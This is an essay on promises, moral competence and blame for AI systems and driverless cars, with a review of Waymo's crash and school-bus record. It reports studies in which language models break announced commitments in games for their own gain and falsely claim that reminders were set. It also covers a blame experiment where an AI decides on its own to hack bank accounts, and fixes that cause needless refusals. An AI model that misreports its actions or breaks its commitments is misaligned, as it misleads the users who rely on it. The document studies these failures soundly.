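Language models can announce an action in words, unlike the planners in traffic simulations, so researchers can compare what a model says it will do with what it does. Most of these experiments use games or office tasks rather than driving, but they are relevant to any car that signals to a pedestrian that it will wait. Other researchers have asked people what they want from driverless cars and whom they blame when a machine causes harm.

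### Announcing one action and taking another

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on six simple games. In each game, every player publicly announces an action and then privately chooses one. Announcements are free, and players are not penalized for departing from them. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, for example, a player who volunteers gets $0. A player who doesn't volunteer gets $1 if somebody else does and loses $5 if nobody does.

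The researchers tested the possible combinations of announcements for groups of three, four and five players. They asked each model five times and used its most common answer. On average, the models departed from the announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. Qwen3-30B did so least often (29.4%) and Gemini 3 Flash most often (68.2%).

Shi and colleagues also sorted these departures by who gained, assuming that the other players did what they had announced. When a model could gain without harming the group, it did so 72.9% of the time. When it could gain at the group's expense, it did so 38.4% of the time. Models sacrificed some of their own payoff to help the group in 27.7% of the scenarios that allowed it. The distinction matters because nobody would object to some departures, such as when a driver says she will stay put and then reverses to let everyone through.

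Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 score the models' reasoning behind 20,428 departures on whether it acknowledged the mismatch. Scores ranged from 1 (no mention of the announcement) to 5 (strategic remarks, such as that nobody could observe the choice). For most models, most of the reasoning scored low. The researchers conclude that the usual failure resembles "unreflective payoff optimization" more than deliberate deception. However, the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and they acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may omit part of what produced its answer.

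It is doubtful that the announcements were promises, because the researchers assigned them. The prompt contained the words "You publicly announced", followed by an action the model had never chosen. Assigning the announcements gave every model the same opportunities, and Shi and colleagues reason that models which depart from assigned announcements would probably also depart from their own. That doesn't follow, because a woman whose colleague pledged £500 in her name might refuse to pay and still keep every promise she makes herself. A model might also do worse with its own announcements, for example by choosing ones that mislead the other players.

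Many of the announcements also fail Searle's condition that the hearer must want the promised act. In the Diner's Dilemma, a group splits a bill equally, and half of the assigned announcements are that the model will order the expensive dish. A model that then orders the cheap dish counts as having lied, although the other diners would be pleased. The researchers also tested one model at a time, and the other players existed only as lines in its prompt, so there was nobody the model could have owed anything to.

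The prompts also told the models to maximise their payout, and did not tell them to keep their word. We can work out how often a program would depart from its announcement if it followed that instruction, ignored its own announcement and believed everyone else's. In the Public Goods game, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and shares equally. With three players, each token put in returns only half a token to the contributor, so the program always contributes nothing. The assigned announcements cover the six amounts from 0 to 5 equally, so the program departs from its announcement in five cases out of six. The same is true of the other two games with six options. In the three games with two options, the program departs half the time. Its average is therefore

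(3 × 5/6 + 3 × 1/2) / 6 = 2/3

GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7% at every group size. The model behaved as if its announcement were an irrelevant line in the prompt. This shows that such a model's announcements are unreliable when it has instructions to maximise a payoff, but it is poor evidence of bad faith. Running the same games without announcements would show how much the announcements affected each model.

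A low rate of departures from announcements isn't clear evidence of good faith either. In the Weakest Link game, a player's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, less a deduction for the player's own effort. In about 80% of these scenarios, Qwen3-30B kept to its announcement even though departing from it would have brought a higher reward and harmed nobody. It may have acted in good faith, or it may have repeated the number in its prompt because it didn't find a better one.

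A planner could treat a car's "safe to cross" panel the way GPT-5-mini treated its announcements. If the planner scores paths only by safety and delay, the panel's message doesn't affect its choice. Engineers who want the car to keep this commitment have to penalize or rule out paths that move off while the panel is lit.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

Tang and colleagues studied promises made by the models themselves. They use the term "empty commitment" for a promise of later action that nothing in the system's tools or set-up can carry out. For example, a chatbot that replies "I'll remind you tomorrow" may be unable to run again until the user writes to it. If the chatbot has a reminder tool but doesn't use it, the promise is unanchored. If it says "Done! Reminder set" when no tool has run, it has made a false claim. An engineer can detect all three as soon as the chatbot replies,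 whereas a broken promise shows up only later.

Suppose a robotaxi passenger asks the car's voice assistant to wait outside a pharmacy, and it replies, "I'll wait here." If the assistant has no connection to the planner, this is an empty commitment. If it can send the planner a command to stay but doesn't, the promise is unanchored. The passenger returns to find the car gone in either case, but the company has to fix a missing connection in the first and a failure to send the command in the second.

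Tang and colleagues assembled 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries and remembering things for next time. They gave each request to models with no tools, with basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and with those tools plus a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass requests to staff. The main test used four fairly small models with published weights, the numerical settings a model learns in training.

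When the models had no tools and no information about what they could do later, 45.9% of their responses failed, with 37.2% making empty commitments and 8.7% making false claims. The failure rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Ministral 3 14B. Adding a scheduler reduced the average failure rate to 14.8%, but 7.6% of the promises that needed a tool were still unanchored, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details.

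Without tools, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in only 4.4% of responses. It usually said that it couldn't do what the user wanted, or explained how the user could do it. It made no false claims in its 5,860 responses across all the set-ups. With a scheduler, it often asked for details before acting, and it left unanchored 1.2% of the promises that needed a tool. These results call for caution because GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the responses, including its own.

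The figure of 45.9% may be too high. Two people labelled a sample of the responses, and they sometimes judged a reply to be an honest refusal or a question when the automatic checker had classified it as an empty commitment. Tang and colleagues calculate that the rate would still be at least 31.5% if the checker was wrong in every such case. The choice of requests affects the rate more. The researchers wrote just over half of the requests from templates, and the models failed more often on these than on requests from existing collections. The failure rate was 26.2% on voice-assistant commands and 12.0% on customer-support requests.

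The experiments tested three fixes that a company can make. The first adds a few sentences to the system's instructions saying what the system can and can't do after it replies. The second adds rules instead, such as never to promise a later action without scheduling it. The third checks each reply before the user sees it and has the model rewrite any that fail. The table gives the changes in percentage points for the four small models. A needless refusal is one where the system declines something it could have done.

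| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Add rules | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Stating the facts helps a model without tools to admit that it can't send a reminder, but it doesn't make a model that has a scheduler use it. Rules prevent more failures but also lead models to decline reminders they could have set. Checking and rewriting looks best in the table, though with a memory tool it raised needless refusals by 5 points. It also never sets the reminder, and only replaces a false promise with an honest statement that the user will have to arrange something else. Users would prefer that to a false promise, but they would much prefer to get the reminder.

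Tang and colleagues' check shows whether a promise can be kept, but not whether anyone is obliged to keep it. The robotaxi company might owe the passenger a waiting car even if the assistant had no way to hold one, because the company put the assistant there to speak to her. Since the check lets engineers find promises that a system can't keep before they release it, a company that didn't look can hardly say that it could not have known about them.

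### Measuring moral competence

A system could keep every promise without understanding why promises matter. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance (producing morally acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for morally appropriate reasons). Haas and colleagues (2026), who set out this distinction, warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it.

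The University of Alabama at Birmingham describes a related paper in *Nature* in which one of its philosophers, with researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argues that moral competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". A driver's motives matter in practice for the same reason, as evidence of how reliably the driver will behave well.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, find three faults in earlier tests. The scenarios often point out the morally relevant features, the scoring covers the verdict but not the reasoning, and few tests check whether a model recognises that it needs more information. They propose measuring five abilities: finding the relevant features, weighing them, saying what reasons those features give, reaching a coherent judgement, and noticing what information is missing. The car in Austin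 did something like the last of these when it asked a remote assistant about the bus. A test of the outcome alone would have missed this, because the assistant's answer was wrong.

Finding the relevant features is harder when irrelevant ones surround them, as they do on any street. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) added morally irrelevant noise to cases and compared the features that eight models listed before and after. The noise changed how many features the models listed but had little effect on their content. The paper presents this as grounds for optimism about the models' moral competence. Such stability is desirable, but it is mainly evidence of consistency, since a model that overlooked the child behind the bus in every version of a case would also be consistent.

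Consistency between judgements raises a similar problem. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses a transitivity test. Someone who puts safety above obeying traffic law, and obeying traffic law above punctuality, should also put safety above punctuality. A person whose priorities were circular would be hard to rely on. But a planner that adds up penalty points always passes this test, however badly the engineers chose the points, because it compares single totals. Transitivity is therefore far from sufficient for moral competence, though it may be necessary.

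*MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026) reports that neither a model's scale nor its results in mathematics, coding and science predict how well it reasons about moral cases. A company therefore can't assume that its next model will reason better about morality just because it writes better code. The models also favoured some ethical theories, including act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences.

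These tests all score what a model writes, but in a car, the planner would also have to use that text. A language model on board could list every morally relevant feature of a street without affecting the car's path.

### The social dilemma and the Moral Machine

In "The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles" (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported six online surveys of nearly 2,000 Americans about the moral choices driverless cars should make. In one survey, 76% said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But respondents preferred to buy cars that protected their own passengers, and many disliked the idea of a law requiring the sacrifice. When they rated how likely they were to buy a driverless car on a scale from 0 to 100, the median was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

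The researchers called this a social dilemma because each person would like others to buy self-sacrificing cars while owning a protective one. They warned that regulation might therefore increase deaths. If driverless cars were safer than human drivers and a law put people off buying them, the additional deaths in ordinary crashes would outnumber the lives the law saved in rare dilemmas.

These were stated intentions about a product that hardly anyone had used. Robotaxis have also changed the choice, since passengers don't buy the car. A milder conflict of interest remains, because a planner like the one by Tolksdorf and colleagues can protect other road users at a small extra risk to its own passengers. Asking passengers about that risk is more realistic than asking them about certain death.

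Edmond Awad and colleagues gathered far more answers for "The Moral Machine Experiment" (2018). Visitors to a website decided whether a car whose brakes had failed should stay on course or swerve, and so who would die. The site collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. These preferences varied in strength by region; for example, the preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and China.

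The respondents were volunteers, and a large share of them were young, educated men, so the results don't represent any country's population well. The format also shaped the answers, because respondents had to pick who would die and couldn't say that the car should treat everyone alike. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered this option in "Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles" (2020), most people chose it.

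Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids had already criticised such dilemmas in "The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars" (2016) for stipulating what will happen and setting responsibility aside. Engineers instead have to plan for risks they can only estimate, and someone may be held responsible for the plan.

Even a perfect sample and better questions would only show what people prefer. Moral Machine respondents tended to spare people of high social status over people of low status, but few would conclude that a car owes less protection to a homeless man than to an executive. A company can learn from public preferences which choices will cause an outcry, but the majority can be wrong about whether a victim was entitled to better treatment.

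### Whom people blame

Experiments on blame usually give participants a short story about a harm and ask them to rate how much each party is to blame. In "Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes" (2020), Awad and colleagues described crashes in cars where a human and a machine shared control and one could override the other. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. The researchers warned that juries might therefore be too lenient on faulty automation.

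However, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) cites two studies of autonomous vehicles in which people blamed the humans less than the systems. The findings may differ because the human's job differed. A person who is supposed to supervise the car has neglected a duty if it crashes, whereas a passenger in a Level 4 car has no duty to drive.

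Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments with people in Britain and the United States. In their story, people lose money when their bank accounts are hacked. In one version, a user tells an AI system to make money by hacking. In another, the user only tells it to make money, and the system decides on its own to hack. They then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100, and the ratings did not have to add up to 100.

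| Who instructs whom | What the instruction includes | Blame for the one who instructs | Blame for the one who hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human instructs AI | make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| Human instructs AI | make money | 50 | 74 |
| AI instructs human | make money by hacking | 57 | 87 |
| AI instructs human | make money | 26 | 94 |

When the instruction left the method open, participants put more blame on whoever chose to hack. When it specified hacking, they put more blame on the human, whichever role the human had. In every role, a human received between 20 and 40 more points of blame than an AI that did the same thing. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less free to refuse. But in a further version, where the AI chose the goal as well as the method, it received almost the same blame as when it chose only the method (73 compared with 74).

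The AI's ratings are far from zero, but they don't refute the many philosophers who think that no existing machine can deserve blame. People readily attribute minds to things that have none. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic film of moving triangles and circles in which viewers saw pursuit, fear and escape. Participants might also give a machine a high score to mean only that it was faulty, or because the question requires a number and has no option for saying that blame doesn't apply.

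In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the company that had developed the AI. In one version, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the AI despite finding in testing that it could attack banks. In the other, the user asked only for money, and the developer had skipped the tests. Participants judged the developer highly causal in both versions and blamed it about equally in each. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user, especially the one who had asked only for money, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

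Carro and Lagnado note that people still hold developers causally responsible for systems that choose their own methods, contrary to what theories of a responsibility gap might suggest. But the gap that Matthias and Sparrow described concerns whether anyone meets the conditions for blame, not whether people blame someone, so this finding doesn't close it. Both fictional developers had also plainly done something wrong. The hard case is a developer that tested its car carefully but missed a rare shadow on a stop arm. If participants blamed that developer as much, that might be evidence of the scapegoating Danaher feared.

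Blame also depended on how the researchers described the machine. In the final experiment, they split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing in both versions. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants spread responsibility over more parties. If the same happens with cars, a company's lawyers could reduce the blame on a remote assistant by describing the perception system, the planner and the braking system separately, even though this wouldn't change how much blame the assistant deserves.

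These results may not carry over to traffic. The bank story involves a deliberate crime, and participants often mentioned intentions in their explanations, but hardly anyone in a road crash intends the harm. The Austin incident also doesn't fit any row of the table, because the remote assistant answered a factual question and gave no order. An experiment could vary whether she answers a question, gives advice or gives permission, and the results would matter to how companies design remote assistance. They would help predict what a jury might think of her, but wouldn't establish whether the jury was right.

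### What people in Britain expect

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the standard of a "careful and competent" human driver for how well a driverless car must drive. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops about what the public made of that standard. They were held in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate groups for drivers and non-drivers. The 84 participants saw casualty figures, questioned an expert and discussed scenarios, which gave them longer to think than participants in a blame experiment, who read a story and react within minutes.

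The share of those surveyed who thought careful and competent driving was a reasonable standard for automated vehicles rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards. The increase was partly due to how the facilitators explained the standard. They showed participants a graph that placed careful and competent driving well above average driving, and people accepted the standard only when they understood this. Some still found the wording vague, and one called it "quite woolly". The ministry says the participants were not a representative sample, so the percentages can't be generalised to the British public.

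Participants thought of good driving as behaviours such as anticipating hazards, leaving room and being considerate, and rarely as a low crash rate. Some wanted cars to show common sense or intuition, which a regulator can't easily write a test for. But an engineer might say that a car that slows down before a child appears is showing part of what people mean by those words.

By the end, 89% of participants agreed that the same standard could apply to people and machines, up from 55%. But in discussion they often expected more of the machines. Non-drivers in Leicester said that an automated car should react correctly to a road sign even when something obscures it, which they didn't expect of a careful human. By that standard, a shadow across a school bus's stop arm would be a poor excuse for failing to recognise it. Participants rarely accepted that circumstances excused a road incident,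 and said a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. However, one non-driver argued that automated cars should get the same leniency as people, who don't all lose their licences after one accident.

Participants did not want companies to set the standard or assess themselves. When asked what evidence of a car's safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose real-world figures on collisions and injuries. Only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent human driver, even though that is what the Act requires. Some drivers in Leicester also wanted the government and industry to explain what would happen to passengers and other road users after an accident.

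Workshop participants wanted companies to show someone who doesn't profit from the answer how their cars behave. This is closer to answerability than to dividing blame between an operator, a developer and a remote assistant, which participants weren't asked about. Their wanting this doesn't create a duty to provide it, but on Scanlon's account, people's expectations can affect what a company owes them if the company knows about and encourages those expectations. A company that advertises its cars as careful and competent, knowing that people take this to mean much better than average, can't fairly defend a crash by saying that an average driver would have crashed too.

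## The road record of driverless fleets

Participants in the British workshops trusted independent audits more than collision figures. For most driverless fleets, nobody outside the company can calculate a collision rate. American operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, but not how many miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and other companies do not, so nearly all the available comparisons with human drivers are of Waymo's cars.

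### Crash rates

Waymo says that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The estimated difference is 55 crashes, which implies about three for Waymo and 58 for the human drivers. The company also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

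Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*). The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, and it did not do significantly worse than them in any type of crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so better equipment explains little of the gap. However, Waymo also worked on the insurance study,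 with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined the crash reports that operators filed from 2021 to 2024. Operators had to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park, whereas people fail to report about half of all crashes. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

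By this test, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. Human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall, but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) shows that the difference varied widely by city: 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result means little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance that would produce about two crashes at the overall human rate.

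| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | Waymo |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | Waymo |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | Waymo |
| Serious enough to report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | Teoh and colleagues |

Some of the human figures are partly estimates. For example, Waymo raises the human rate of injury crashes because roughly 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%, which is still large.

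More awkwardly, the operators write the descriptions that independent researchers rely on. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify crashes from the same federal reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of these from the operators' descriptions. Human readers may do better, though they have the same descriptions. This is a stronger reason to distrust figures on who hit whom than to distrust the overall crash rate, which includes crashes regardless of who caused them.

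Jang also found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Such a car has no passengers to injure, which explained about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes hurt someone. Waymo responds that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbags are down by the same 82%. That is a good answer, since empty seats can't make crashes less frequent.

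### Which human drivers?

Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in the same areas, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. It adjusts for the districts where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day, and it leaves out freeways. The company says this comparison measures how its cars change the status quo, which is the right question for a legislature deciding whether to allow them.

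A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver needs a comparison with good drivers rather than average ones. So does anyone who accepts the British standard of a careful and competent driver. Waymo says that it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive, and that there are no suitable public data on taxis. It does simulate an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, but this gives an estimate for a single situation, not a crash rate. The published figures therefore show that Waymo's cars crash less than people do on average, but not how they compare with good drivers.

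Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion about either group. Teoh and colleagues found no report of a fatal crash in the data for 2021 to 2024. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers have one fatal crash in every 100 million miles. Over 50 million miles they would average half a fatal crash, and the chance of having none would be

e^(−0.5) ≈ 61%

so a fleet no safer than they are would probably have had a clean record too. Even 271 million miles without a fatal crash would happen by luck about 7% of the time, which is more than the 5% that researchers usually allow. Waymo itself says that it hasn't driven far enough to report deaths separately. It has run simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in which its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they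 depend on how well the company's simulator imitates the people involved.

### The school-bus record

In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving round a stopped school bus. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, the car stopped beside the bus, then drove round the front of it and past the stop arm while students were getting off. Waymo said the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle of approach. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

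The regulator suspected that there had been other incidents. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) describes a letter in which the Austin school district listed 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a Waymo car passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the regulator NHTSA, Waymo explained why some of its cars had stopped for a school bus and then moved off. The cars are designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. Some stopped cars then calculated that they were in the bus's way and moved off to avoid delaying it.

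The cars thus broke a rule about school buses because, in rulebook terms, their planner ranked keeping out of the buses' way above staying stopped. The planner had also acquired a condition for ending the wait that isn't among the three events in the Texas statute. A crash rate could not have revealed either fault, and engineers had to examine how the system reached its decisions to find them.

The engineers identified the behaviour in October, and Waymo sent a software fix to its cars between 5 and 17 November. Meanwhile, the Austin district asked the company to stop operating while school buses were running. Waymo refused, and its later statement did not explain why, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the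 cars.

The fix did not end the violations. According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, the district counted at least five after Waymo assured it that the problem was solved, although some of those cars may not yet have had the update. By 5 December, there had been 20 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. Waymo filed its recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Every car already had the new software, so the recall took none off the road. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations and no collisions.

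On 12 January 2026, when the recall fix had been in place for eight weeks, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the morning was clear and that the car had been the first vehicle to stop. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, found that another vehicle passed the bus before the assistant answered, and that the vehicle behind the Waymo car followed it past. The recall had addressed a different fault by changing what the cars gave priority to, whereas this car had not determined whether the rule applied and received a wrong answer.

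The NTSB said it also knew of a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another violation in Austin on 25 March, while children were boarding.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked. The agency said in its notice that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

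That reply is consistent with NHTSA's notice, which doesn't date the later incidents. It is also better evidence in Austin than elsewhere, because School Transportation News reports that all 519 of the district's buses have cameras that record illegal passes. But a car can break the rule without getting a citation, as happened in the first incident in Waymo's recall report, on 22 September 2025. School buses also run much less in the summer, so eight months without a citation include perhaps six months of regular school bus service.

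### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was empty, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Land Line's account of the preliminary findings adds that the girl had got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between it and the one ahead. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistant in Michigan called emergency services.

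*Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the girl. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has less than a fifth as much kinetic energy at 6 mph as at 14 mph, so if the model is right, quick braking may have spared her a much worse injury.

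However, the comparison starts when the girl appears, and the speed at that moment also matters. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. If the car had braked just as hard over the same distance, it could have stopped completely from

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph.

This rough calculation suggests that a driver going only slightly slower might not have hit her at all. The car had reason to go slower because other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was appropriately cautious so close to a school at drop-off time, and whether it kept to the speed limit. The NTSB's findings so far describe the paths of the girl and the car but don't assign a cause. Waymo's claim may be true, but it doesn't settle whether the car was driving as carefully as it should have been.

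### Work zones and freeways

In April and May 2026, several Waymo cars in Arizona and California drove past closed ramps or into construction zones. The company stopped its freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). The recall report described more than a dozen such incursions, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). The cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

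On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles carrying out a traffic break, in which police slow down the traffic behind them. A video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the department as finding "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets and said that the recent construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

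Waymo has cited its crash reductions in earlier disputes, but they would be a poor answer to this ban because they cover only surface streets. The absence of injuries is more relevant, but it offers limited reassurance to road workers, who rely on drivers to stay out of the lanes closed off by cones and can't tell whether an approaching car will miss them.

### Safer on average, unreliable with buses

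None of the recorded school-bus violations was a crash, so they don't affect the crash rates, and neither record is a reason to doubt the other. Waymo's cars could have passed every stopped school bus in Austin and still had 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as long as they never hit a child.

People often break the bus rule. School Transportation News reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year in Austin, down from at least 10,000 before the district installed cameras. Waymo's 20 are a tiny share of these, but its cars are also a small share of traffic. A fair comparison would need each group's rate of illegal passes per hundred stopped buses, which Waymo could presumably calculate for its own cars. If a fleet met 3,000 stopped buses and passed none illegally, we could be about 95% confident that it passes fewer than one in 1,000. A software change would weaken that evidence,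 as the September 2025 release did.

The district also said that fewer human drivers were now repeat offenders. Waymo is harder to classify. Its cars run the same software, so the 20 violations look like one driver repeating the same offense. But the fleet covers more miles in a week than most people drive in a lifetime, so it would be unfair to expect as few violations from it as from one commuter. The violations do count against Waymo because they continued after it knew about them and had announced a fix.

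Waymo's refusal to stop running during school hours has a serious argument in its favor. In Austin, the company reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.25 for human drivers. If human drivers took over the cars' trips mile for mile, there would be about 2.7 more injury crashes per million miles, so stopping the cars could have hurt more people than it protected. However, Waymo doesn't seem to have made this argument, and the argument doesn't rule out putting safety drivers in the cars for a few hours a day.

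The argument also treats the duty to stop as a means of reducing injuries overall. The Texas statute requires each driver to stay stopped, and makes no exception for those who are safer than average. A surgeon with a lower death rate than other surgeons still wrongs a patient he operates on without consent. Similarly, the student who was still in the road when a Waymo car drove past had a complaint that the company can't answer by pointing to pedestrians it didn't hit in Phoenix. The averages are still a good reason to let the fleet operate.

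Fleet data can test a commitment to a result. If Waymo undertakes to keep the risk of injury below the human average, its crash rates on surface streets are strong evidence that it has done so. Counts of violations can also show that a fleet doesn't reliably follow a particular rule, as they did with the rule on stopping for school buses. But a record with no violations would not show that the system was pursuing the goal of waiting, because any record of stops is also consistent with other rules. Counts also can't show that anyone had a duty to stop for the children. Waymo's cars, or Waymo on their behalf, had that duty regardless of how many violations there were.

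A company's response to violations is better evidence than their number of whether it accepts that it owes something. Two fleets could pass the same number of stopped school buses, but one company might pay the fines while the other took its cars off school routes and explained itself to the parents. Waymo fixed the fault it had found within weeks and filed a recall, but it kept its cars on the road during school hours against the school district's wishes.

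## Four cases in which someone was held to account

A fleet's record covers thousands of events, but a prosecutor, jury or tribunal has to decide who must answer for a single one. They did so after a test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, a robotaxi dragged a woman in San Francisco, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a young couple in Florida, and an airline's chatbot misstated a refund rule. Nobody pursued the machine, although the airline came close to suggesting that its customer should pursue the chatbot.

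### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, some distance from the nearest crosswalk. Uber was paying a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system registered.

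| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
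| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

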